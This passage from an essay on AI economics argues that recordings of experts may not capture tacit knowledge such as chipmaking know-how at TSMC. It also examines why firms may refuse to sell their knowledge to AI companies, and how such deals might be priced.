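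But those 300 years of recordings would all cover the same four months. They would include thousands of ordinary days, but they couldn't show both a decision and its results if the results took five months to appear. An accountant's recordings might also miss the end of the financial year. An advanced chip can spend three months or more in the factory, so a chipmaker's recordings would show the results of only those changes that engineers made in the first few weeks.

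Reed doubts that recordings would be enough at TSMC, and Transformer adds that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods. A video shows which setting an engineer changed, but not which other settings the engineer considered changing. Engineers who narrate their work can give some of the reasons for their choices, but not the ones they can't put into words.

Apprentices pick up tacit knowledge by watching others and by trying the work themselves while someone corrects them. A model could perhaps learn some of it from video, but TSMC's experience building a factory in Arizona suggests that supervised practice is hard to skip. TSMC could show its new staff there anything it had written down or filmed. In 2023 it still postponed the start of production by a year, citing a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it planned to send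 technicians from Taiwan.

### Why firms may refuse to share

Firms may not want to make such recordings, since their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Many AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. Patel's essay suggests that firms will guard their data even more closely as AI improves. If anyone can run AI engineers as good as Tesla's engineers, Tesla's remaining advantage is its self-driving software and the millions of hours of driving data behind it.

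Davidson proposes two kinds of deal. In one, the firm sells its knowledge outright to an AI company. AI trained on that knowledge could be useful across the whole economy, so the AI company could offer more than the firm expected to earn by keeping the knowledge secret. It might pay in its own shares.

Some chief executives would refuse to share their firm's knowledge because they want to keep running their own business, and others might hold out for a better price. Suppose that the combined knowledge of ten firms is worth $3 billion to an AI company, and that each firm would lose $100 million in profits by sharing. A price of $200 million each would leave everyone better off. But if the AI company needs all ten, any one of them can block the deal by demanding most of the $3 billion. If the ten firms know much the same things, the AI company needs only one of them, so each has a reason to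 sell before the others do.

The price is also hard to agree on because, as Arrow described in 1962, buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. An AI company could estimate the value by training on a sample first, but the sample may not contain the rare cases that make a firm's experience valuable.

Davidson also proposes that the AI company train a version of its model that only the firm may use. The firm keeps its advantage, which is now in a model instead of in its employees. But it has to trust the AI company not to use the data elsewhere, and its employees may not want to help train their replacement. Laws on customer data could delay some deals, though Davidson doubts they would be a serious obstacle. This arrangement also reduces the benefit of pooling experience, since each version learns from only one firm.

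Davidson thinks competition will overcome most of this reluctance, because once one firm in an industry has AI workers, its rivals will find it hard to go without them. The argument is good when applied to industries with many similar firms, such as accountancy or haulage, but weaker for TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips and has no rival of similar size to catch up with. An AI company that wanted to expand chip production quickly would therefore need knowledge from a firm that could refuse to share it for a long time.
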